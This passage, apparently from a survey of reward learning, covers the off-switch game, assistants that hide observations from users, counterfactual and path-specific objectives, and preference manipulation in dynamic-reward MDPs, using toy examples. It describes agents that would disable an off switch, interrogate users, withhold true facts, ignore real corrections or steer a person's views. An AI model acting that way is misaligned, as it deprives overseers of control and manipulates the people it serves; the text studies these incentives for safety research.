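When the child in the career example asked a parent, the parent's answer determined which reward function was right. Suppose instead that either $R_B$ or $R_D$ is already correct, with even odds, and that the parents only have opinions about which. The mother is right 90% of the time and the father 60%. These figures are invented, but if a right answer is worth 1 to a parent and a wrong one 0, they fit the formula above with $\beta \approx 2.2$ for the mother and $\beta \approx 0.4$ for the father.

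| Parent asked | Belief in $R_B$ after "banker" | Belief in $R_B$ after "doctor" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Father | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each answer is equally likely from either parent, so neither question shifts the child's belief on average. The mother's answer is still more informative. If the right career were worth 10 in both cases and the wrong one nothing, choosing without advice would be worth 5, asking the father first would be worth 6, and asking the mother first would be worth 9.

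The picture changes with the original rewards, where banking pays 10 if $R_B$ is correct and medicine pays 1 if $R_D$ is. Let $p$ be the child's belief in $R_B$. Banking is then worth $10p$ and medicine $1 - p$, so the child chooses medicine only if

$$10p < 1 - p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

After the mother says "doctor", $p$ is still 0.1. Banking is worth 1 and medicine 0.9, so the child becomes a banker against the advice of a mother who is right nine times out of ten. Neither of her answers would change the decision, so asking her is worth nothing.

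Asking both parents can change the child's choice. If their errors are independent and both say "doctor", $p$ falls to 2/29, or about 0.07, and the child chooses medicine. Both say "doctor" only 29% of the time, so asking them raises the value of the plan from 5 to only 5.07. In the gridworld, each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, which is more than the 0.07 gained by asking, so the agent would go straight to the money.

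This agent isn't rigging anything. It has no reason to avoid a parent, because an answer can never lower its expected score when asking carries no penalty. It ignores the mother because its reward functions make wrongly missing a banking career ten times as bad as wrongly missing a medical one. That can be reasonable, just as a doctor may treat a dangerous disease that is only 10% likely. But if 10 and 1 are just the units in which somebody happened to write the two functions, the child's career depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The parents' answers don't help, because they concern which function is right, not how the two compare in size. Multiplying $R_D$ by 100 would reverse the result. After the mother said "banker", medicine would be worth 10 and banking 9, so the child would become a doctor against her advice. The designer has to set this relative scale when choosing the candidate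 reward functions.

### What the agent may do to its teacher

Everitt and colleagues find that a direct learner's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward. As with the thermometer reading, the data can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible. If the board also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its beliefs based on what that source said.

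The result depends on the same three assumptions as the results for current-reward agents, applied to the user's data. The data must affect the world only through the agent, carry no information about how the world works, and play no part in the reward. If the user's reward includes having said "well done", the third assumption fails, and the agent has a reason to make the user say it.

Even when all this holds, an agent can make data more informative in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose the child could raise the mother's accuracy from 90% to 99% by questioning her further. Her "doctor" would then be convincing enough to act on, and the plan would be worth

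$$\tfrac12 (9.9) + \tfrac12 (0.99) \approx 5.45$$

instead of 5. The child would give up as much as 0.45 for this improvement, whether the questioning meant a long talk over dinner or keeping her awake all night. Nothing in $R_B$ or $R_D$ counts her distress.

A defender of assistance games can reply that people dislike interrogation and their true reward reflects this, so a robot that serves their actual preferences will weigh that dislike against what it could learn. This reply is good if the candidate reward functions include the dislike and give it enough weight. But the agent is then safe because its designer listed the right possibilities, which the incentive result does not ensure by itself.

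### The off-switch game

Being switched off is also a kind of feedback. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once and prevent any interference, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

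Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is 4 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1. If the human is rational, she will stop the action exactly when it is bad, so waiting is worth 3. In general, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

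The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and shutting down, is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot treats the switch as a source of information about $U$. If a random event such as lightning triggered the switch instead, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

The robot's incentive to wait weakens when the human makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability $e$ regardless of the stakes, waiting in this example is worth $3 - 5e$, and the robot prefers to act at once when $e$ exceeds 40%. A robot that is certain that $U = 4$ will bypass her if there is any chance she will stop it.

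Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out the case where the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if it is uncertain enough and her decisions follow the real value closely enough. They consider it right that the robot doesn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

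Designers cannot get around the condition by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate her utilities. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if its estimate includes uncertainty, so using a machine-learning model that outputs a single best guess is risky.

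In the game, the robot has no other way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it did, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself whether to shut down.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

In all these games, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever keep information from her. An action interferes with her observations if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but shows her strictly more. They proved that an optimal assistant sometimes has to interfere, for one of three reasons.

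An assistant may interfere with what a person observes because it knows something that it has no other way to tell her. For example, an assistant might detect a gas leak and be able to communicate only by blanking a thermometer's display. If she knows what a blank display means, the warning is worth more to her than the temperature reading she loses. The interference here exists only at the level of single actions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere.

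The assistant may also hide something to find out what she likes. Suppose it wants to know whether she prefers tea or coffee, and one of the two cups has gone cold. If she knows which is cold, she takes the hot one and reveals nothing about her taste, so the assistant has an incentive to hide this from her. The incentive arises when she decides by immediate outcomes alone. It disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences.

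The last reason comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person is choosing between options A and B, A is better by either 1 point or 9 with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. If she knows the margin is 1, the model predicts that she picks B 27% of the time. If she knows only that the average margin is 5, it predicts that she picks B less than 1% of the time. On average, she loses 0.135 points if she is told the margin and 0.03 if she isn't. An assistant that relies on this model to learn from imperfect people will therefore keep a true and relevant fact from her for her own good.

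Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception. If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty. But users of real systems rarely know the policy, and a user who believes a doctored display will be misled.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with around ten possible reward parameters or fewer. One difficulty is that the assistant must plan under uncertainty. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy amounts to solving a POMDP, and large POMDPs are generally intractable. Finding good policies for both players is also hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game repeated over $T$ rounds,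 in which the human sees a hidden state and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Their efficient algorithms achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the reward that the best joint policy in hindsight would have achieved, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, under standard assumptions about computation. The 63% guarantee holds only if the human also follows a suitable algorithm.

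Laidlaw and colleagues gave up such guarantees and trained a neural network. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, along with an extra training signal for correct placement, raised its share of the house to 7%. But the assistant and the person then no longer share the same reward, and the researchers warn that such an assistant might keep the person from building to do the work itself. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero,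 separates predicting from acting. One network estimates the plan and the person's next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these estimates to choose actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated person mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, some trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The two that assumed people roughly maximise reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted real behaviour badly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people managed 25%, and they produced the worst assistants. The best ones came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained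 to predict or imitate people:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

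The study shows that a machine can infer a complicated fixed goal from what people do, but it offers little evidence about how such a machine would treat its teachers. The goal was a blueprint on the participant's screen, so the assistant had a settled answer to learn, and it could only move around and place or break blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with a system trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply in this setting.

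They propose to train language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be $\theta$. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, though it could still gain by fooling the judge.

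## Using the reward that would have been learned without interference

The designer of a direct learner has to supply a rule for how people's words relate to their wishes. An agent can do without this rule if it aims at the counterfactual reward, the reward function people would have taught it if it had behaved in some fixed, harmless way. The agent cannot change this reward through anything it does to people, because the reward depends on how they would have acted in a situation that did not occur.

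Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose we tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in the envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows this instruction properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because the note already exists. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. We could instead tell it to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what somebody else would have written.

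This gives people an hour longer to think than a note written an hour ago. But they would spend that hour without the agent, so unlike the owner of the house-tidying robot, they couldn't learn from watching it work. A default policy of tidying the house in some ordinary way would restore some of that learning.

### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

The construction starts from any reward-learning process $\rho$ and any default policy $\pi$. In a given environment $\mu$, the default policy produces each complete history with some probability, and $\rho$ turns each history into probabilities over reward functions. Averaging over the histories gives

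$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The agent's actual behaviour does not appear on the right-hand side, so the rule $\eta_\pi$ assigns probabilities to reward functions based only on the environment, as the definition of uninfluenceability requires. The agent uses its actual history only to work out which environment it is in.

The construction works even if $\rho$ lets the agent pick any reward function, because the default policy then determines the choice. It also works for the chess player that could swap its goals before a coin toss. If the default is to leave the goals alone, and the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, an agent that plays White earns its reward when White wins, whether or not it makes the swap. Unlike the arithmetic repair of a riggable process, the construction only averages probabilities, so it never gives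 a reward function a negative weight.

### Wristbands at a concert

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and the robot's impression of a customer's age is right two times in three. At the door it can give a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID. Asking for ID reduces its reward by 1. A human checks 1% of customers, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar the robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to somebody without one.

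The robot's best policy is to give everybody a wristband. This earns it 0.99 per customer on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Armstrong and O'Rourke remove the incentive by having a drink earn 1 if the customer *would* have a wristband had the robot always asked for ID. Only adults get wristbands under that default policy, so the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer is an adult, which the robot cannot change. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults.

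The robot doesn't have to follow the default, which would be a bad way to run the door because asking for ID loses the robot 1 point per customer. It never asks, because knowing a customer's age for certain would gain it only a third of a point at the bar. About a third of the customers it serves are therefore still under age. Using the counterfactual reward removes the robot's reason to hand out false wristbands, but the designers still have to decide how bad it is to serve a minor.

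### Predicting what people would have taught

In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that uses the counterfactual reward maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$$

The states $S_t$ are the real ones. $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that people would have put in place by time $t$ if the agent had followed the default policy. To analyse this agent, Everitt and colleagues draw a twin network, a causal influence diagram with two copies of most variables. One copy represents what happens, and the other what the agent predicts would have happened under the default policy.

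No path in the diagram leads from the agent's real actions to the counterfactual reward function $\tilde\Theta_t$. The real reward function $\Theta_t$ matters to the agent only as evidence about $\tilde\Theta_t$. Under the same three assumptions as for current-reward agents, the only reason the agent could have to influence $\Theta_t$ is to make it more informative about $\tilde\Theta_t$. The agent might still question people forcefully, as with direct learning.

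An agent could estimate $\tilde\Theta_t$ in three steps. First, it learns from experience how people revise the reward function in various circumstances. Next, it uses the current run to infer background facts, such as what this user is like. Finally, it predicts what the user would have done if the agent had followed the default policy.

Everitt and colleagues use a default policy on the rocks-and-diamonds board that goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has explored the board and knows what happens on the user's square can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It doesn't need to visit the user to do this, and stepping on a parameter square would not change its aim.

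A counterfactual agent only has to predict how people revise a reward function, and it can observe those revisions. This is an advantage over direct learning, where the agent has no data to check the likelihood its designer supplied. A counterfactual agent also doesn't need to assume that people are approximately rational. That assumption fails for feedback the agent has tampered with, because a person the agent has tricked may not choose as the Boltzmann model predicts.

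The prediction is reliable only if the way people form judgements can be learned and is the same in both worlds. Both conditions are hard to meet. An assistant that has talked to its user every day has no examples of what the user thinks after a month without it, so it has to extrapolate. If those conversations have also changed how the user weighs evidence, the assistant will learn the user's present way of judging and wrongly apply it to the world without the conversations. Everitt and colleagues add that the prediction can require a lot of computation.

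### How the default policy settles the answer

Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and the child knows this. If the learning process is riggable, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. With a counterfactual reward, the designer's choice of default policy determines which parent's answer counts. On the career gridworld, this gives the following results, where each score includes the 0.1 penalty for the agent's single step.

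| Default policy | Reward function used | What the agent fetches | Score by the mother's answer | Score by the father's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | $R_B$ | Money | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask the father | $R_D$ | Stethoscope | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ask neither | Half $R_B$, half $R_D$ | Money | 9.9 | −0.1 |

All three versions are uninfluenceable, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one over another. A designer who thinks the mother knows best can build that in.

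If the default is to ask neither parent, the agent fetches the money even if both parents want it to become a doctor, although this default seems the most neutral because it leaves both of them alone.

A default policy must therefore give people a chance to teach, which influences them to some extent. The wording of a fixed list of questions, for example, may still push people towards certain answers, but the construction prevents the agent from choosing the wording to get the answer it prefers.

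Even an agent that does nothing affects people who expect it to act. In the envelope example, the person who writes the note would notice that the machine had not started. They might then write a different note, or look for the fault instead of writing one.

The published experiments do not test whether the default policy is good. In the gridworld experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, the comparison agent was a counterfactual agent whose default policy was to walk east to the mother. The experimenters scored both agents by the reward function that the counterfactual agent was maximising, so no agent could have beaten it once it was fully trained. The results therefore don't show that the mother's answer is what anybody intended.

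### Real corrections that the agent may ignore

Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a household robot whose default is to stand still starts to clean an antique table with bleach, and its owner tells it never to use bleach on wood. The owner would not have said this if the robot had stood still, so the correction need not change the reward function the robot maximises, even though the owner is sincere and right.

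This is a serious drawback, because the main reason to learn a reward while acting on it was to let people catch the agent's mistakes. The corrections that respond most directly to the agent's behaviour are the least likely to occur under the default. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use to people who want control over the agent in the world they actually live in.

They propose an alternative for such cases, called the causal counterfactual. At the concert, it counts only the drinks served to customers whom a human has checked, with +1 for an adult and −1 for a minor. The human picks customers at random, so the robot cannot affect who gets checked. The robot also can never be sure that a given customer was not checked, so it has to treat every drink as if it might count. The robot therefore gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults.

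The general version uses two rare events that the agent cannot make more or less likely. One can happen only if people give a certain signal, and the other only if they don't. Each event has its own reward function. Once people have given the signal, the agent can rule out one of the events, so it pursues the other event's reward function. The real signal therefore controls the agent, but the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing it. This requires the designers to find suitable events that the agent can never rule out completely.

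Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, just as one kind of current-reward agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function. If the counterfactual reward caused problems, people could replace the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function. The robot would not resist the change and would then obey the owner's rule about bleach.

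### Leaving the person out of the calculation

The counterfactual reward protects only the reward function. The agent that earns reward for its teacher's smiles still gains by drugging the teacher if people would have taught it that reward function anyway, because its counterfactual reward then also counts smiles.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example, because it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. The market price of an asset is another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

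They divide the state of the world into a delicate part $Z$ and the rest, $S$. To value an action $a$, the agent first works out what values $Z$ would take after a default action $\bar a$. It then calculates the total reward that $a$ would lead to if $Z$ took those values:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. In the causal influence diagram, this removes every path that runs from the action through $Z$ to a reward and keeps all the others. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. If the teacher's mood is the delicate part, the agent gains nothing by drugging the teacher or by cheering the teacher up through good work.

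Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent values the short way at nothing, as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. In this example a designer could penalise pushing people into rivers, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the penalty.

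If the person falls in for some other reason, or the agent pushes them in by accident, the agent does take the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43.

A path-specific objective also differs from the counterfactual reward in that it starts each comparison from the present state, rather than following the default policy from the beginning of the episode. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes that as given and has no reason of its own to pull them out. Similarly, a recommender that has shifted its user's tastes by accident would treat the new tastes as its starting point, so small changes could add up over time without the agent ever aiming at them.

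### Earlier methods as special cases

Several methods fit this scheme. They differ in what they treat as delicate and in the values they assign to it when scoring an action.

| Method | Delicate part | Values used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward agent | Reward function | Its present value |
| Counterfactual reward | Reward function | What it would be under the default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces ratings | What would follow from a second, independent draw from the agent's own policy |
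| Recommender scored by a model of the original user | User's preferences | What they were before any influence |

For their counterfactual reward, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. Path-specific objectives do not need this assumption, so they can also cover things like opinions, which affect many other things.

Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled way to set the values of the delicate part is to use a trustworthy default policy, if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. Otherwise, the designer can use a rule for how that part usually changes, or keep it at its present value if it is unlikely to change much.

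Experiments generally can't measure a path-specific effect that extends over more than one time step. Suppose a recommender's choice determines what a user reads today, and today's reading affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. To score the choice, we need the clicks that follow from what the user actually read, combined with the opinions that would have followed from reading something else. No trial can put the same user in both situations. A designer can calculate both in a simulation, but estimating them in the real world requires further assumptions.

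### Influence nobody intended, and influence people want

Removing an agent's incentive to change people makes it safe only if its unintended effects on them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and note that other methods of this kind also depend on it. Stability is hard to prove. In their simulated recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

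Effects that nobody intended can also be systematic, a problem Farquhar and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. Suppose the articles that most interest a user, given their present views, also happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. A path-specific recommender will show these articles because they are interesting, and the user will be radicalised even though the recommender gains nothing from it.

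The method also removes good influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests it in two small games. In one, a player is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat while an opponent watches. The player gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for making the move that suits its type. The opponent attacks only players who retreat, so a weak player gets 2 by defending, as a strong one would, and 1 by honestly retreating. If the calculation leaves out the effect on the opponent, a weak player gets 1 for retreating and nothing for defending, so the agent learns to be honest.

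In the other game, the agent sees a number and the opponent bets on it after seeing the agent's signal. The agent earns its reward only through the opponent's bet. Without that path, every signal earns the same reward, so the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating with people as well as deceiving them.

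Their own method, shielding, checks each new policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes and does better than the last safe one. With shielding, the agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and its check goes through every possible situation, which may be infeasible in larger problems. Each game lasted one round against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and the best policies were easy to work out by hand.

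Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people welcome some changes to their preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms, but the causal diagram would be the same as for a change he would hate. Ashton and Franklin apply this criticism to path-specific objectives, to rewards based on a user who never met the system, and to a related proposal that penalises "unnatural" shifts in preference.

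They conclude that a recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, and should ask before it changes their preferences. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. But they concede that a recommender could deliberately change the meta-preferences first, and then change the ordinary preferences with the user's consent.

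## When the person's own preferences change

Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to question the assumption in direct learning that both requests are evidence about one hidden reward function. Alice's preferences may have changed between the two requests.

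The assistant may also have caused the change. If it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, it will soothe her worries. Alice ends up content with her diet and her assistant, though her earlier self would be horrified. Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no single reward function that settles whether the assistant should serve the earlier Alice or the later one.

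### A decision problem that includes the person

Their model, the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), adds the person to an ordinary Markov decision process:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

In a DR-MDP, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of the agent's actions. Each $\theta$ is a cognitive state the person could be in, and $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score the person would give a step while in cognitive state $\theta$. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ covers both the world and the person, so an action can change both. A DR-MDP has no fixed reward function like the intended reward $\Theta_*$ in Everitt and colleagues' model, which stayed the same even if the program's reward function changed.

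Each $R_\theta$ can score any step, including those that happen while the person is in a cognitive state other than $\theta$. A former smoker can have firm views about how an assistant should treat them if they start smoking again. Carroll and colleagues speak of cognitive states instead of preferences because existing reward-learning methods can't separate what people prefer from their beliefs, moods and appetites. They doubt that someone who turns down a second breakfast has changed their preferences, but they leave the modeller to decide what counts as a change.

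To judge a policy $\pi$ from the standpoint of one cognitive state, we apply its reward function to every step up to the horizon $H$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy maximises $EU_\theta$ for every reachable $\theta$, where $\theta$ is reachable if some policy of the agent could bring the person into that state. The designer of an ambiguous DR-MDP has to decide which of the person's selves matters before choosing a policy. Otherwise, the designer can choose a policy that is best under every reachable $\theta$.

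Influence also needs a definition, since people change without any help from machines. Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. A policy influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

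An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes influence that is only a by-product of optimal behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible gains nothing from changing people, but its objective still creates an influence incentive if random behaviour changes them. The definition covers good teaching as well as deception.

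### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an agent can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob scores the agent's actions as follows.

| | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

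Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the agent scores each step with the reward function Bob has at that step, then adds up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The first act of influence scores −100, because it is still scored with natural Bob's function, and every later one scores 100.

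| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The best policy is therefore to influence Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Scoring every step by Bob's final reward function is even worse. The agent then shows him the material even when there is only one step, because his changed reward function scores that step at 100.

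A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob gains far more from his new interest than he lost at the start, so perhaps the agent should influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up scores over time, and that a point counts the same for Bob before and after the influence. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. A defender might also say that if Bob really hated the idea, he would have scored the first step much lower than −100. But to prevent the influence, he would need to lower that score in proportion to the horizon. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

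Real-time reward looks worse in a smaller example. Suppose a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 in real-time reward, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The agent therefore influences the person, which neither self wants, because the influenced self scores both options higher. The child who accepted a penalty to hear "banker" from the mother made the same mistake.

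### The same numbers with a different story

Natural Bob seems to be the right judge, and a designer might hope for a rule that always favours the uninfluenced self. Carroll and colleagues tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

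Many people would now side with the influenced self, although others would call the nudging paternalistic. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so if natural Bob is the right judge in his case and energised Diana in hers, no objective that depends only on that structure can be correct in both.

This argument applies to any formula of the same general type as the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. It depends on both judgements being right, and a critic can object that the model leaves out what distinguishes exercise from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description would include whatever matters, but they doubt that anyone could supply one for a system like a social media feed, where every choice of post pushes a user towards some hobby, holiday or political party.

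A more technical suggestion is to make the person's cognitive state part of the state of the world and use a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this always works if the state also records the history and the designer has already chosen how to score a complete run. Standard algorithms can then find the best policy. But the designer still has to choose between the preferences of Bob's two selves before writing the reward function.

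### Why long horizons favour influence

A short horizon protected Bob, and Carroll and colleagues' theorem about permanent switches of reward function explains why this protection runs out. It assumes a finite, deterministic world in which one action in one particular state makes the switch. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Every optimal policy influences the person at a long enough horizon if, for some positive $\epsilon$,

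$$\bar r(\text{some policy after the switch}) - \max \bar r(\text{any policy that never switches}) > \epsilon$$

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the right state, makes the switch and then acts to earn the high average. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along the way doesn't affect the average over an endless run. This policy outperforms any policy that never switches by more than $\epsilon h$ at every sufficiently long horizon $h$, so no policy without influence can be optimal.

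The theorem would cover Bob if his conversion were permanent. Influence would then earn 100 − 10 = 90 more per step, and his initial dislike would count against it only once. A stronger initial objection would only increase the number of steps needed for influence to be the better policy. If natural Bob scored the first act of influence at −100,000 instead of −100, influence would still be better from 1,113 steps onwards.

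The condition fails when the benefits of influence fade. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less on each later step. At a horizon of 5 steps, influence earns 4 in total and inaction earns 5. At 6 steps influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to 15 steps, when the totals are 19 and 15. At 16 steps it falls behind again. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. Without knowing more about how the person responds, nobody can infer from a test at one horizon that an agent will leave people alone at another.

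### Holding on to the first self

The opposite approach is to score every step by the person's initial reward function $R_{\theta_0}$. If Bob starts in his natural state, the agent leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow returned to his natural state, the agent would ignore his new preferences and steer him back to being a conspiracy theorist.

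Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They take the term from debates about whether advanced AI could keep a whole society's values from changing, and apply it to a single person. A therapy chatbot could keep a client endorsing the unhealthy habits of thought he started with, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the chatbot would have kept them the same.

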